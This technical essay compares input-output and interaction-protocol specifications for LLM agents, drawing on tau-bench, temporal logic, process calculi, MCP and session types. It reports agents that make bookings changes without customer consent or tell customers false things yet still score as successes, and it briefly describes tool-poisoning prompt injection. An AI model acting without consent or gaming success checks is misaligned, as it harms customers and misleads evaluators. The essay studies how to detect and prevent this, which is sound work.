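# Specifying AI behaviour as interaction protocols instead of input-output requirements

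## Single responses, whole exchanges and the rule used as an example

A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough that someone can check the system against it. Specifications for AI systems built on large language models can be written in two broad ways. An input-output requirement covers a single response to a given input. For example, if a customer asks how many bags a ticket includes, the response should give the right number. An interaction protocol states which participant may take which action at each point of an exchange, such as a rule that an agent may cancel a booking only after the customer has agreed.

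Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of longer interactions, that much of the early work on language models tested them on isolated prompts. Input-output requirements suit that setting well. Protocols come from an older branch of computer science, the study of programs that run side by side and exchange messages. The choice between the two became urgent once developers gave language models tools and let them act.

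### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and puts out text. An agent is a model inside a program that calls it repeatedly and carries out some of what it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the program behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". The program executes any tool call, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. When the user replies, the next prompt includes the earlier messages and tool calls as well as the reply.

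Anthropic's documentation for its agent software includes a small example of the same loop. A user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model runs the tests (three fail), reads two files, edits the code and reruns the tests, then writes a sentence reporting that they pass. Anthropic counts this as four turns. OpenAI would count one, because Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the agent's reply. Because the definitions differ, it is safer to count individual steps.

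An agent's output includes more than its last message. Bolin points out that the main product of a coding agent is often the code it changes on the user's machine; for an airline agent, it would be the changed booking. When a long run approaches the prompt's maximum length, the program replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. The summary could also omit a customer's early "yes" or "no".

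Li and colleagues write a run as a sequence (q₁, r₁, …, q_T, r_T), where q_t is the input at step t and r_t is the model's response. The history h_t is everything up to and including q_t. Judging a single response means asking whether r_t is good given h_t. A single question and answer has T = 1. In longer runs, the response also affects the next input, so a clarifying question can be the best response available even if it looks like a poor answer when judged alone.

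### The airline rule

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents. In its airline part, a second language model plays the customer from a script, and the agent has a written policy and a set of tools. Six of the tools change the database by booking or cancelling reservations, sending compensation certificates, or updating flights, passengers or bags. Before any such change, the agent must "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes)", as quoted in *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a paper on enforcing such rules.

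Here are two invented runs involving a reservation R:

- **With consent:** request(R), lookup(R), describe(R), yes(R), cancel(R), report(R)
- **Without consent:** request(R), lookup(R), describe(R), pushback, cancel(R), report(R)

In both, the customer asks for a cancellation, and the agent looks up the booking and describes what it is about to do. The customer then says either yes or something like "stop asking and get on with it", and the agent cancels either way.

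Lookups and messages don't change the database, and a tool call in *τ-bench* always has the same effect on the same database. Both runs start from the same data and make the same single change, so they end in the same state. Any check based only on the final state must therefore give both runs the same result. *τ-bench* also checks that the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, such as a refund total. That check can't distinguish the runs either, because the agent's messages can match word for word when the customer's messages differ.

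Yao and colleagues acknowledge that full reward may be necessary but not sufficient for success, for example when an agent acts without explicit confirmation. They accepted this limitation in exchange for a check that is fast and needs no human judgement. When Sikaroudi tested the rule with impatient simulated customers, 13 tasks in one run involved an unconfirmed change, and 8 of them still earned full reward.

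A judge with more information could do better. At the time of the cancel call, the prompt contains the pushback, so an input-output requirement that treats the entire history as input could mark that call as wrong. This blurs the border between the two kinds of specification. Much then depends on how much of the history the judge receives, and on whether anyone has stated what to look for in it. The successor test, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), defines the state of a run as the databases plus a log of everything that happened, and allows checks on that log in ordinary language. However, each task uses only some of the available checks, and in the new telecom part success depends on the final state alone.

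### Events, traces and transition systems

An event is a recorded step of an exchange that a specification can mention, such as a message, a tool call or an approval. A trace is the sequence of events in one run. Machine-learning papers usually call this sequence a trajectory.

If a log holds only tool calls, the two airline runs have identical traces, and no rule about consent can tell them apart. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) similarly object that ordinary logs show which tools an agent called and with what parameters, but not whether its statements to the customer matched the data. They sort an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating. The confirmation rule restricts only writing, but whether it allows a write depends on what was communicated.

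A trace describes one run, whereas a transition system describes everything a system could do. A transition system consists of states with labelled steps between them, and its traces are the sequences of labels along paths from the initial state. Sikaroudi encodes the confirmation rule with two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". Lookups are available in both, but tools that write to the database are available only in "confirmed". A customer message containing a yes leads to "confirmed", and any other customer message leads back to "chatting". In the run with consent, the yes makes the cancel step available. In the run without it, the pushback leaves the system in "chatting", where the cancel step is unavailable, so that run is not a trace of the system.

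Sikaroudi's general definition is a tuple (S, A, s₀, F, δ), where S and A are finite sets of states and actions, s₀ is the initial state, F is the set of final states, and δ is a relation that gives the possible next states for an action in a state. An action can have several possible next states because the outcome may depend on what a tool returns. Every state must have a path to a final state.

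The agent's possible behaviour can also be written as a transition system. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the agent loop as transition rules, with one rule for querying the model and another for turning its output into a tool call. The protocol is a second transition system that describes what the agent is allowed to do, and the agent complies if every one of its traces is also a trace of the protocol.

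### Safety, liveness and the temporal operators

In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of requirement on running programs. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider made both precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops, and a property as a set of such sequences.

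- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that puts the whole run in P.

For the airline, "the agent never changes a booking without a prior yes" is a safety property. The run without consent violates it at the cancel call, and a later yes doesn't undo the violation. "Every change the customer confirms eventually goes through" is a liveness property. An unfinished trace can't violate it, because the change might still come however long the customer has waited.

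An airline needs both a safety property and a liveness property, because an agent that refuses every request satisfies the safety property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, defined as a set of runs, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The theorem does not cover requirements that compare several runs, such as treating two customers alike.

Temporal logic is a formal language for such statements. "Always A" means that A holds at every point from now on, and "eventually A" that it holds now or at some later point. "A until B" means that B comes at some point and A holds at every point before it. A first attempt at the confirmation rule is:

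`(not change) until yes`

This is too strong. It requires the yes to arrive, so a customer who asks about baggage and leaves would put the agent in breach. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a property that is neither pure safety nor pure liveness, because it forbids something before B and also promises B. Dropping the promise gives a weaker operator, "weak until" or W:

`((not change) until yes) or always (not change)`

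The rule is now a safety property, but it is too lax, since one yes allows every later change. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) contains an encoding of the airline policy that has much the same effect. It denies a booking unless the customer has confirmed, but the confirmation can be for any reservation and appear anywhere in the relevant message history. If a customer agrees early in a call to cancel R, that yes could also allow a change to another reservation ten minutes later. Sikaroudi's two states are stricter about timing, since permission ends with the next customer message that doesn't contain a yes, but they don't tie the yes to a particular booking either.

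To tie it down, the rule has to name the change. For each change c:

`(not do(c)) W describe(c)`

`always (if describe(c) then ((not do(c)) W yes(c)))`

The agent may not make a change before describing it, and after each description it must wait for a yes to that change. The run without consent violates the second line when the agent calls cancel. This version still lets an agent make the same change twice after a single yes, which is harmless for a cancellation but expensive for a booking. One sentence of airline policy therefore has at least three formal readings, and they classify some real conversations differently.

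The liveness half needs "eventually", plus an exception for customers who change their minds:

`always (if yes(c) then eventually (do(c) or withdraw(c)))`

Real runs are finite; *τ-bench*, for example, stops an agent after 30 actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for agents, therefore uses a version of temporal logic for finite traces, in which "eventually" means before the end of the run. Under this definition a finished run can fail a liveness requirement but an unfinished one still cannot, so checks made while an agent runs concentrate on safety. Kamath and colleagues test each proposed tool call by checking whether the trace so far would still comply with the call added. Their rules use "before" and "after", and can refer to data as well as the sequence of calls. For example, an agent may open an order only after successfully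 looking up a customer's identity, and only if that customer owns the order.

### Specify the exchange, or score the output

Sikaroudi argues for specifying the exchange by comparing two places to put a rule: the prompt and the interface. In most agent software, the confirmation rule is a sentence in the prompt. The model has every tool at every step, and the developer trusts it to use them in the right order. Withholding the write tools until the customer agrees "turns the rule from a request into a property of the interface". Kamath and colleagues add that many harms come from sequences in which no single action is wrong in itself, such as reading private data before checking identity.

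Researchers who score the output point to how much conversations vary. Yao and colleagues observe that runs of the same task can differ enormously and still succeed, so they check only the outcome. Others score quality directly, with reward models (models trained to score outputs) or rubrics (weighted lists of written criteria). Language models often act as judges, and Li and colleagues cite a study in which such judges agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time. A judge can also assess tone or harmfulness, which *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) contrasts with properties that a program can check.

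Evaluators can score whole exchanges as well as single responses or final states. Sharma and colleagues built AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then score full traces against them. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet traces with perfect reward on the successor test, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. That figure needs careful interpretation because the most common breach, writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, often doesn't affect the outcome. Cao and colleagues disqualify a run for certain violations, including policy breaches and false statements to the customer. Using a language model as judge, they found that 27% to 78% of the successes reported on *τ-bench* were corrupt by that standard.

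Both approaches can therefore consider the whole exchange. One specifies in advance which steps are allowed, and the other measures how good the run or its result was. They disagree on four questions: what each kind of specification can express; whether anyone can turn free conversation into events definite enough to check, given that "go ahead" may or may not count as a yes; whether agents follow a protocol they are given; and how each approach fails in deployed agents.

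## Process calculi and the claim that interaction cannot be reduced to input and output

An input-output requirement treats a system as a function by stating what kind of output it should produce for a given input. In 1997 the computer scientist Peter Wegner argued that such functions cannot describe interactive systems. If he is right, anyone who specifies an agent answer by answer is using the wrong mathematics. His claim about what machines can compute does not hold up, but his more modest claim about the history of an interaction does.

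### Wegner's argument and the replies

The standard mathematical model of an algorithm is the Turing machine. It starts with its whole input on a tape, works step by step without receiving anything more from outside, and leaves its output on the tape. Wegner added input and output actions that can happen during the computation, and called the result an interaction machine. In Wegner's view, tasks such as driving home and reserving an airline seat need an interaction machine.

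The formal argument is that however many inputs someone writes down in advance, the environment can always send another in response to what the machine has just done. The possible inputs are therefore infinite sequences, and there are too many of these for any program to list. Wegner concluded that interaction machines are more powerful than Turing machines, even if they only repeat what they receive. For example, a person who cannot play chess can take half the points against two masters by playing both at once and relaying each master's moves to the other.

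Wegner also concluded that people could specify the separate interfaces through which passengers, travel agents and staff use an airline reservation system, but not the complete system. He thought it would generally be impossible to prove that such a system never misbehaves.

In later work, Dina Goldin and Wegner accepted the original Church–Turing thesis, that Turing machines can compute every function that an algorithm can. They called the stronger reading, that Turing machines capture all computation, a myth that Turing never intended. They also proposed a "persistent" Turing machine, which keeps its memory from one input to the next.

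Critics replied that interaction does not let a machine compute any new functions. Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, objected that Wegner's definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one, which concerns the functions a machine can compute.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2001), in *Beyond the Turing Limit*, studied a Turing machine that reads and writes a symbol at every step, forever. It works on infinite sequences instead of finite ones, but its rule for responding is still an ordinary program. They could take it past the Turing limit only by adding "advice", outside information that may be uncomputable. They use advice to model upgrades that people make to a system while it runs. With suitable advice, the machine can decide which Turing machines accept their own descriptions, a problem that no Turing machine can solve.

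Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, replied to a version of the argument by Wegner and Eugene Eberbach. They required any supposedly stronger model to settle some problem that Turing machines cannot, and to be physically possible to build. They argued that many of the claims for stronger models depend on describing an endless search, which is not the same as completing one.

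The critics are right about computability. The environment is the source of the sequences that cannot all be listed. At any moment the machine has received only finitely many symbols, and a program can determine what it does next. Wegner was also too pessimistic about proofs. Customers can send infinitely many sequences of messages, but checking the two states of Sikaroudi's airline system is enough to prove that no sequence unlocks the write tools unless its latest message contains a yes.

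### What a function of the history leaves out

It remains true that the right response depends on the history, not just the latest input. For example, the correct answer to "what is my balance?" depends on earlier deposits.

As with the airline's cancel call, a specifier can write this as input and output by making the whole history the input. For language models, that description is almost literal. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) treats each response as a sample from a distribution that depends on the whole conversation so far. An agent that takes turns with a single partner is then a function from histories to probabilities of responses, so its interaction does reduce to input and output.

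Classical automata theory counts two machines as equivalent if they accept the same strings. Researchers at the Dutch institute CWI and Eindhoven University of Technology explain in ERCIM News that this criterion is too coarse for interaction because it ignores the points at which choices remain open. They also found that earlier formal versions of interaction machines left the notion of interaction very implicit.

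Process calculi are small formal languages for describing systems that communicate. They can explicitly represent the choices a system leaves to its partners, several parties acting at once, and channels created during an exchange.

### CCS and the pi-calculus

Robin Milner's Calculus of Communicating Systems (CCS) is one of the simplest. Amadio (2025), in *Operational methods in semantics*, gives it these operators:

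- `0` does nothing.
- `a.P` performs the action a and then behaves as P.
- `P + Q` behaves as P or as Q, and the first step settles which.
- `P | Q` runs P and Q side by side.
- `νa P` makes the action a private to P.
- A named process such as `A = a.A` can refer to itself, which allows loops.

Each action a has a counterpart, ā. When one process is ready for a and another is ready for ā, they can take both in a single joint step. From outside, this appears only as a silent step, written τ. The sender always has to wait for a receiver. The process `a.0 | ā.0` can take this joint step, or either half can interact with a third process instead. In `νa (a.0 | ā.0)`, only the joint step is possible, because νa prevents outside processes from using a.

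The parallel operator matters when two agents share something. Suppose two booking agents each follow the rule "sell a seat only after checking that it is free". If both check the same free seat before either sells it, they sell it twice, even though each response is correct given that agent's own history. A function from one agent's history to its responses does not show this problem, but a process description of both agents and the seat does, because the rules for `|` generate every order in which the steps can occur.

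Milner's later pi-calculus extends CCS by letting processes send each other the names of channels. During an exchange, an airline agent could create a private channel, send its name to the customer and to a refunds specialist, and leave them to talk on it. No other process can use the channel unless one of these three passes the name on. Session types, which fix the order of messages on a channel, build on this calculus.

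### Two booking agents with identical traces

A standard pair of processes shows what it means to leave a choice open. Let a be the customer asking to give up a flight, b the customer taking a refund, and c the customer taking a voucher.

- **Open agent:** `a.(b + c)`
- **Committed agent:** `a.b + a.c`

After the request, the open agent lets the customer take either the refund or the voucher. The committed agent chooses one when it accepts the request, so only that one is then available. Amadio gives an equivalent example with vending machines.

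Both agents have the same traces: nothing yet, a, a followed by b, and a followed by c. A rule about single traces therefore passes both or fails both, and a score that depends only on the trace is the same for a given run whichever agent produced it. If the protocol is the open agent, the committed agent's traces all comply with it, but a customer who wants a voucher may find that the committed agent offers only a refund.

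Bisimulation is a stricter comparison. A relation between states is a bisimulation if, whenever it relates s to t:

- for every step from s to some s′, t has a step with the same label to some t′, and the relation holds between s′ and t′;
- for every step from t to some t′, s has a step with the same label to some s′, and the relation holds between s′ and t′.

Two systems are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates their starting states. Suppose a bisimulation related the open agent to the committed agent. The committed agent can take a and reach a state that offers only b. The open agent has to match that step, and its only a-step leads to `b + c`, so the bisimulation must also relate `b + c` to `b`. But `b + c` can do c, which `b` cannot match, so no bisimulation relates the two agents.

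A logic about possible steps can express the same difference. The formula "after every a, a c-step is available" is true of the open agent and false of the committed one. Amadio shows that two states are bisimilar exactly when no formula of this logic is true of one and false of the other. The temporal formulas used for the confirmation rule describe single runs, so they cannot express that a c-step is available after every a.

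If the visible history determines a system's state, equal traces guarantee bisimilarity, and a function from histories to available actions describes the choices adequately. Bisimulation is needed when the same visible history can leave the system in different states. This can easily happen with a language model, because sampling may lead to different states or because the surrounding program has replaced old messages with a summary. Testing can also expose the committed agent if the log includes what the customer tried and could not do. In an open chat, customers can always ask for a voucher, so a missing option appears as a written refusal. Missing options matter most where forms, buttons or tool lists determine which actions are possible.

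Strong bisimulation, the version defined above, treats silent steps like any other steps. Weak bisimulation lets a system take any number of silent steps before or after a visible one, so `a.τ.b` and `a.b` are weakly bisimilar. Weak bisimulation still distinguishes `b + c` from `τ.b + τ.c`, because the second process silently chooses between `b` and `c` instead of leaving the choice to the customer.

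### Schlapbach's model of MCP

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. A server offers tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its parameters. A client in the agent program calls them on the model's behalf.

Schlapbach (2026), in *Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols*, models MCP in the pi-calculus and compares it with schema-guided dialogue (SGD), an older research framework in which a dialogue model reads descriptions of the services it can use. An SGD "intent" such as booking a flight has required details, optional details and a flag for transactions that need approval. Schlapbach translates each intent into an MCP tool, dropping the flag, and presents a proof that the two are strongly bisimilar. According to the paper's own rules, a successful call proceeds like this:

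- **SGD:** Intent, *invoke*, Execute, *execute*, Result
- **MCP:** Tool, *call*, Validate, *τ*, Execute, *execute*, Result

The definition requires each step to be matched by exactly one step, and it treats *invoke* and *call* as the same label. After the *invoke*/*call* step, a bisimulation must relate SGD's Execute state to MCP's Validate state. Execute can perform *execute* immediately, whereas Validate can only take its silent step, so strong bisimulation fails. This mismatch does not appear in the proof because the proof follows the MCP tool through two steps and compares only the states at the end.

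Weak bisimulation allows the extra step, but it still fails because SGD's rule checks only that the required details are present, while MCP's also checks their types and permitted values. In one of Schlapbach's examples, the departure airport must be Zurich, JFK or Heathrow, so a request to leave from Paris would go ahead in SGD but produce an error in MCP. The translation also turns SGD's Execute state into an MCP term, ToolCall, for which the paper gives no transition rule. If SGD also checked values, and its Execute state were translated to Execute rather than ToolCall, weak bisimulation would hold for a single intent that needs no approval.

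A more serious problem is that the proof establishes nothing about the difference in approval, which matters most for safety. In the SGD rules, a transaction may take the *execute* step if approval is in place, but approval is a side condition and does not appear in the label. Bisimulation compares labels, so if approval is always in place, the condition has no effect and the comparison cannot distinguish a booking that needs consent from one that doesn't. If approval can be missing, the SGD transaction stops while the MCP tool, which has no such condition, continues, so the two are not even weakly bisimilar.

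Later in the paper, Schlapbach makes approval an action in its own right. Simplified, a tool that writes data becomes:

`call(params).approval(confirm).(if confirm then execute else cancel)`

Every path to *execute* now passes through *approval*, so the structure of the process guarantees their order. This is an improvement because approval is now an event in the trace. However, SGD intents have no *approval* step, so the new tool is not bisimilar to the intent it came from. The paper's final theorem, that a suitably extended MCP is equivalent to SGD, therefore doesn't follow.

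The process also leaves open who sends the approval. If the model can send on that channel, it can approve its own call and the theorem about order still holds. And if two calls are waiting on the same channel, one to cancel R and one to book another flight, a single yes could release either. The pi-calculus can repair both faults with a new channel k for each call:

`call(params, k).k(confirm).(if confirm then execute else cancel)`

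The agent program creates k and gives it to the customer's confirmation dialog but not to the model. A yes on k can then release only the call that came with k. Naming the change, as in yes(c), served the same purpose in the temporal formula.

### MCP's gaps under the current specification

Schlapbach lists four things that MCP lacks: a machine-readable transaction flag, structured ways to recover from errors, declared dependencies between tools, and a formal protocol for human approval. The paper cites the November 2025 version of MCP, but the current version is from July 2026, and the list needs some correction.

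The point about the flag was already too strong when the paper appeared, since MCP has had tool annotations since March 2025, according to a Model Context Protocol blog post (2026). A server can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with outside systems. A client that follows the defaults assumes that a tool with no annotations may make destructive changes, so it would treat Schlapbach's example of an unlabelled tool for deleting users with caution. But annotations are only hints. A server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, and clients must not trust annotations from servers they don't trust. A safety proof therefore cannot rest on annotations alone. The post recommends leaving guarantees to mechanisms such as sandboxes and network controls.

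The Model Context Protocol's current specification, *Tools* (2026), states that there "SHOULD" always be a person able to deny a tool call. This makes human approval a recommendation, because "should" is weaker than "must" in such standards. The same page leaves the form of user interaction to each implementation. The protocol's annotation group still lists how annotations should relate to human approval as an open question.

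A developer could build an approval step from parts of the July version. A server can answer a tool call with a request for more input, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. This replaces an earlier mechanism in which servers sent such requests themselves. An airline's server could refuse to cancel R until the repeated call carried an acceptance. The server still relies on the client to have asked a person, since it receives only the field that the client filled in.

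The gap in error recovery is narrower than the list suggests. MCP separates malformed requests from failures during a tool's execution, and returns those failures with feedback that a model can use to try again. An annotation can also mark a tool as safe to repeat. But MCP has no field for declaring a recovery plan, such as "retry three times, then ask the user", or for declaring that one tool must run before another.

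A server can enforce some ordering of calls by making one call require data that another returns. In an example from the specification, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier, and another needs that identifier to add an item. This resembles passing a new channel name in the pi-calculus, except that MCP does not keep the identifier private. It is an ordinary string that the model has to carry from one call to the next. The specification therefore advises servers to check the caller's permission on every call or, if they have no authentication, to use identifiers that expire and are hard to guess.

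Such identifiers matter more now because the July version removed sessions and the opening handshake, according to the change list from the Model Context Protocol (2026). Schlapbach's rule for negotiating capabilities at the start thus describes an older version of the protocol. Any copy of a server can now handle any request without shared storage, according to the release announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026).

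The new version also restricts where developers can enforce a protocol. A server's list of tools must not change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. An MCP server therefore cannot hide its cancellation tool until an earlier call reports that the customer has agreed. The agent program can still do this, because it selects which tools to show the model at each step. Alternatively, the server can keep the tool visible and reject calls that arrive before the customer has agreed.

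### Calculi for agent programs

Schlapbach also gives a theorem against "tool poisoning", an attack that hides instructions in a tool's description. If descriptions are typed as inert text, the agent cannot execute them as code. But the hidden instructions can work without being executed, because the language model reads the description and they influence what it writes next. Schlapbach's calculus does not include the language model, so it cannot represent that influence.

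Garby and colleagues include the model in their language, LLMbda. It extends the lambda calculus, a notation for functions, with operations that add a prompt to the conversation, sample a response, branch the conversation temporarily and clear it. Every value carries a label, such as "untrusted" or "secret", that follows it through the computation. They proved a noninterference theorem and checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. The theorem limits how far data with one label can influence results with another, and it covers agents that write and run their own code. On the banking part of AgentDojo, a test of resistance to hidden instructions, an agent written in LLMbda resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

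In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) also starts from the lambda calculus but studies whether an agent's configuration is complete and whether its loop stops. A counter limits the loop to a fixed number of rounds, so the loop stops provided that every model and tool call ends. The proofs, checked in the proof assistant Coq, cover models that always give the same response to the same input. Liu used a tool based on the calculus to check 835 agent configurations from GitHub and classed 94.1% as structurally incomplete. Many were not broken, because the missing part was in the program code. Only 54% of warnings based on the configuration files alone were correct, compared with at least 96% in samples where the tool also read the code.

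Both calculi treat an agent as a function with some memory, which works for an agent with a single partner. Neither has an operator like CCS's `|`, which runs independent parties side by side and lets them communicate, so neither can describe the two agents selling the same seat.

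## Session types and global protocols

Developers using a process calculus find a fault such as the double booking by working from a description of every participant. With session types, they instead agree on a protocol first, then check each program against its own part of the protocol, before any program runs and without looking at the others.

### Two parties and duality

An ordinary type describes a value, such as a number or a date. A session type describes a whole conversation on one channel, as seen from one end. Kohei Honda introduced the idea for two parties in 1993, and the constructs below follow a 1998 paper by Honda, Vasconcelos and Kubo:

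- `!t; S` sends a value of type t and continues as S.
- `?t; S` receives a value of type t and continues as S.
- `⊕{a: S, b: T}` picks one of the labels, sends it, and continues with the type next to it. This is an internal choice.
- `&{a: S, b: T}` waits for the other side to pick a label. This is an external choice.
- `μX. S` is a loop: each X inside S goes back to the start.
- `end` closes the conversation.

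*Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types* (Honda, Yoshida and Carbone, 2008) gives the example of a book buyer with the type `!string; ?int; ⊕{ok: !string; ?date; end, quit: end}`. The buyer sends a title and receives a price, then either quits or accepts, sends an address and receives a delivery date.

The airline's confirmation rule can take this form, from the agent's end:

```
Agent = μX. &{ ask:     ?question; !answer; X,
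               request: ?change; !description;
                        &{ yes: !receipt; X,  no: X },
               bye:     end }
```

The customer's type follows mechanically. Swap every `!` with `?` and every `⊕` with `&`, and leave the rest alone:

```
Customer = μX. ⊕{ ask:     !question; ?answer; X,
                  request: !change; ?description;
                           ⊕{ yes: ?receipt; X,  no: X },
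                  bye:     end }
```

The result is called the dual. If the two ends of a channel have dual types, each side is always ready to receive what the other sends, so comparing two programs' types is enough to check that they are compatible.

In the temporal formula, yes(c) had to name the change it approved. The session type achieves part of the same effect through the order of messages. A `yes` can only follow a description, and the conversation returns to the start after one receipt, so one `yes` cannot cover two changes. But the type doesn't compare values, so an agent could describe the cancellation of R, receive a `yes`, and send a receipt for cancelling something else.

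The two choice symbols also show who chooses. After the customer's request, the open booking agent has the type `&{refund: ..., voucher: ...}`, so the customer chooses. The committed agent would need `⊕` instead, and would have to send its choice to the customer.

Session types are closely linked to linear logic, in which a proof must use each assumption exactly once. According to *session type* (2024), an entry in the online mathematics wiki nLab, Caires and Pfenning established a correspondence with one version of linear logic in 2010, and Wadler established one with another version in 2012. Propositions correspond to session types, proofs to processes, and simplifying a proof to communication. This correspondence is one reason to think the constructs above are more than a convenient notation.

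### Three parties and projection

Duality works for two-party sessions because each party has only one counterpart. Honda and colleagues give a three-party example in which two buyers pool their money to buy an expensive book. The seller quotes a price to both, the first buyer tells the second how much she can pay, and the second accepts or quits. Splitting this into three two-party sessions loses the order of events across channels, including the requirement that the second buyer decide only after hearing from the first. An airline has the same problem if a supervisor must approve cancellations, because the customer must consent before the supervisor approves, and the supervisor must approve before the change is made.

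The solution in the 2008 paper is a global type, which describes the whole exchange from outside. Here is one for a customer C, an agent A and a human approver H:

```
G = C → A: request.
    A → C: describe.
    C → A: { yes. A → H: review.
                  H → A: { approve. A → C: done.    end,
                           deny.    A → C: refused. end },
             no.  A → H: close. end }
```

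Projection turns G into one local type per participant. The sender of a message gets a send or an internal choice, and the receiver gets a receive or an external choice. Anyone else skips the message. In the results below, each action begins with the name of the partner:

```
Customer: A!request. A?describe.
          A⊕{ yes. A&{ done. end, refused. end },  no. end }

Agent:    C?request. C!describe.
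          C&{ yes. H!review. H&{ approve. C!done. end,
                                 deny. C!refused. end },
              no.  H!close. end }

Approver: A&{ review. A⊕{ approve. end, deny. end },  close. end }
```

The approver's type is the hardest to derive. The approver doesn't see the customer's answer, so projection has to merge the approver's behaviour after a `yes` with its behaviour after a `no`. Under the definition in *Less is More Revisited* (Hou, Yoshida and Kuhn, 2024), the merge succeeds because both branches begin with a message from the agent, and the approver can tell from the message's label which branch applies. If G lacked the `close` message, the approver would wait for the agent in one branch and end in the other. These behaviours don't merge, so projection would fail. It should fail, because after a `no` the approver would wait forever for a case that never came.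 The original 2008 rule would have rejected G even with `close`, because it required a bystander's behaviour to be identical in every branch.

Hou and colleagues prove that if every program fits its projection, no participant receives a message it isn't ready for, and the exchange never gets stuck before everyone has reached `end`. They also prove that anyone waiting to send or receive eventually does so, provided that no possible message is put off forever. Their proof covers messages that pass only when both sides are ready. *Generalising Projection in Asynchronous Multiparty Session Types* (Majumdar and Mukund, 2021) states a similar guarantee for messages that wait in queues: if a global type projects onto every role, the resulting system is free of deadlock and does exactly what the global type describes. The paper adds that the standard projection rule rejects some common designs, such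 as load balancing, and extends the rule to accept more of them.

About ten years after the 2008 paper, Scalas and Yoshida found that several published proofs for the more permissive kind of merging were wrong. The proofs assumed that any two participants' views of each other would stay dual, which isn't true when a third participant's choice determines which messages the two exchange. Hou and colleagues show that the theorems were right and only the proofs needed replacing, although some later authors had taken the errors to mean that the method itself was unsound.

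The guarantees also have conditions. In the 2008 paper, a program is guaranteed to be free from deadlock only if each part of it joins only one session at a time and the partners invited to each session are ready. Suppose an agent and an approver are in two sessions at once. The approver won't answer in the second session until it receives a message in the first, and the agent won't send that message until it receives the answer. They deadlock even though both follow the protocol of each session.

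A second limit, more important for the airline, is that session types cover only messages, and the cancellation in G isn't one. An agent could cancel the booking right after the request and still exchange every message in the right order. To prevent this, the booking system has to join the protocol as a fourth participant, B, which receives `cancel` only after `approve`. The agent must then send B a message such as `keep` in the other branches, or B's projection fails as the approver's did without `close`.

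A program doesn't have to match its projection exactly. Under subtyping, a participant can safely accept more kinds of message than its type lists, and send only some of the kinds its type allows. A customer who always says `no` therefore still conforms to G.

### Participants that nobody can type-check

A type checker reads a program's source and follows every send and receive in it. It can't check the customer or the language model, because neither has such source. Nobody can tell from the model's weights whether it will wait for a `yes` before it sends `cancel`.

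Sikaroudi notes that research on session types already handled untrusted participants with a monitor, which enforces the type while the participant runs. The monitor holds a copy of the participant's local type. If the next message fits, the monitor lets it through and moves on to the rest of the type. Otherwise, it blocks the message. In the run without consent, the agent's monitor has reached the point where the agent waits for `yes` or `no`, so it would block a `cancel` to the booking system. Concordat, Sikaroudi's general-purpose library for language-model agents, applies a simple version of this idea by withholding tools.

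Monitoring preserves only the safety part of the guarantee, which is that no forbidden message gets through. A monitor can't make a model send the message that is due. If the agent receives a `yes` and then does nothing, or keeps trying calls that the monitor blocks, the approver waits forever. The proof that no participant gets stuck doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every participant takes its turn.

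### ZipperGen

Another option is to have ordinary code, rather than the model, send and receive every message. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents ZipperGen, a Python tool that works this way and calls models only to fill in values.

A message sequence chart is a diagram from a telecommunications standard, with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. One chart shows one run. ZipperGen's language describes many runs at once, in a single global program, and the tool projects that program onto each participant. Writing distributed software this way is called choreographic programming. (Pact, another choreographic language for agents from 2026, uses game theory to analyse the agents' choices.) Apart from sequencing, the ZipperGen language has four main constructs:

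- `msg A(x) -> B(y)`: A sends x, and B stores it as y.
- `act A: y = f(x)`: A runs f on x. The function can be a model call, a tool call or a decision by a person.
- `if c@B then ... else ...`: B alone decides which branch to take.
- `while c@B do ... exit ...`: B alone decides whether to go round again.

The theory treats f as opaque. It uses only the input and output types of f, such as text and a true-or-false value, so the proofs hold whatever the model outputs.

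Each branch and loop needs a named decider because the other participants can't see the decision. Bollig and colleagues illustrate this with a loop in which A tosses a coin and B takes a step, for as long as the coin comes up heads:

```
while heads@A do { act A: heads = toss();
                   act B: b = step() }
```

A and B must go round the same number of times, but A never sends B anything, so B has no way to know when to stop. No distributed version of this program can work without extra messages. ZipperGen therefore adds them. In simplified form, it produces these two programs:

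```
A: while heads { send "continue" to B; heads = toss() }
   send "stop" to B

B: while A sends "continue" { b = step() }
```

ZipperGen sends the decision to every other participant that appears in the branch or loop, so projection never fails, although this adds traffic. The `close` message in G served the same purpose, but the developer had to notice that the approver needed it.

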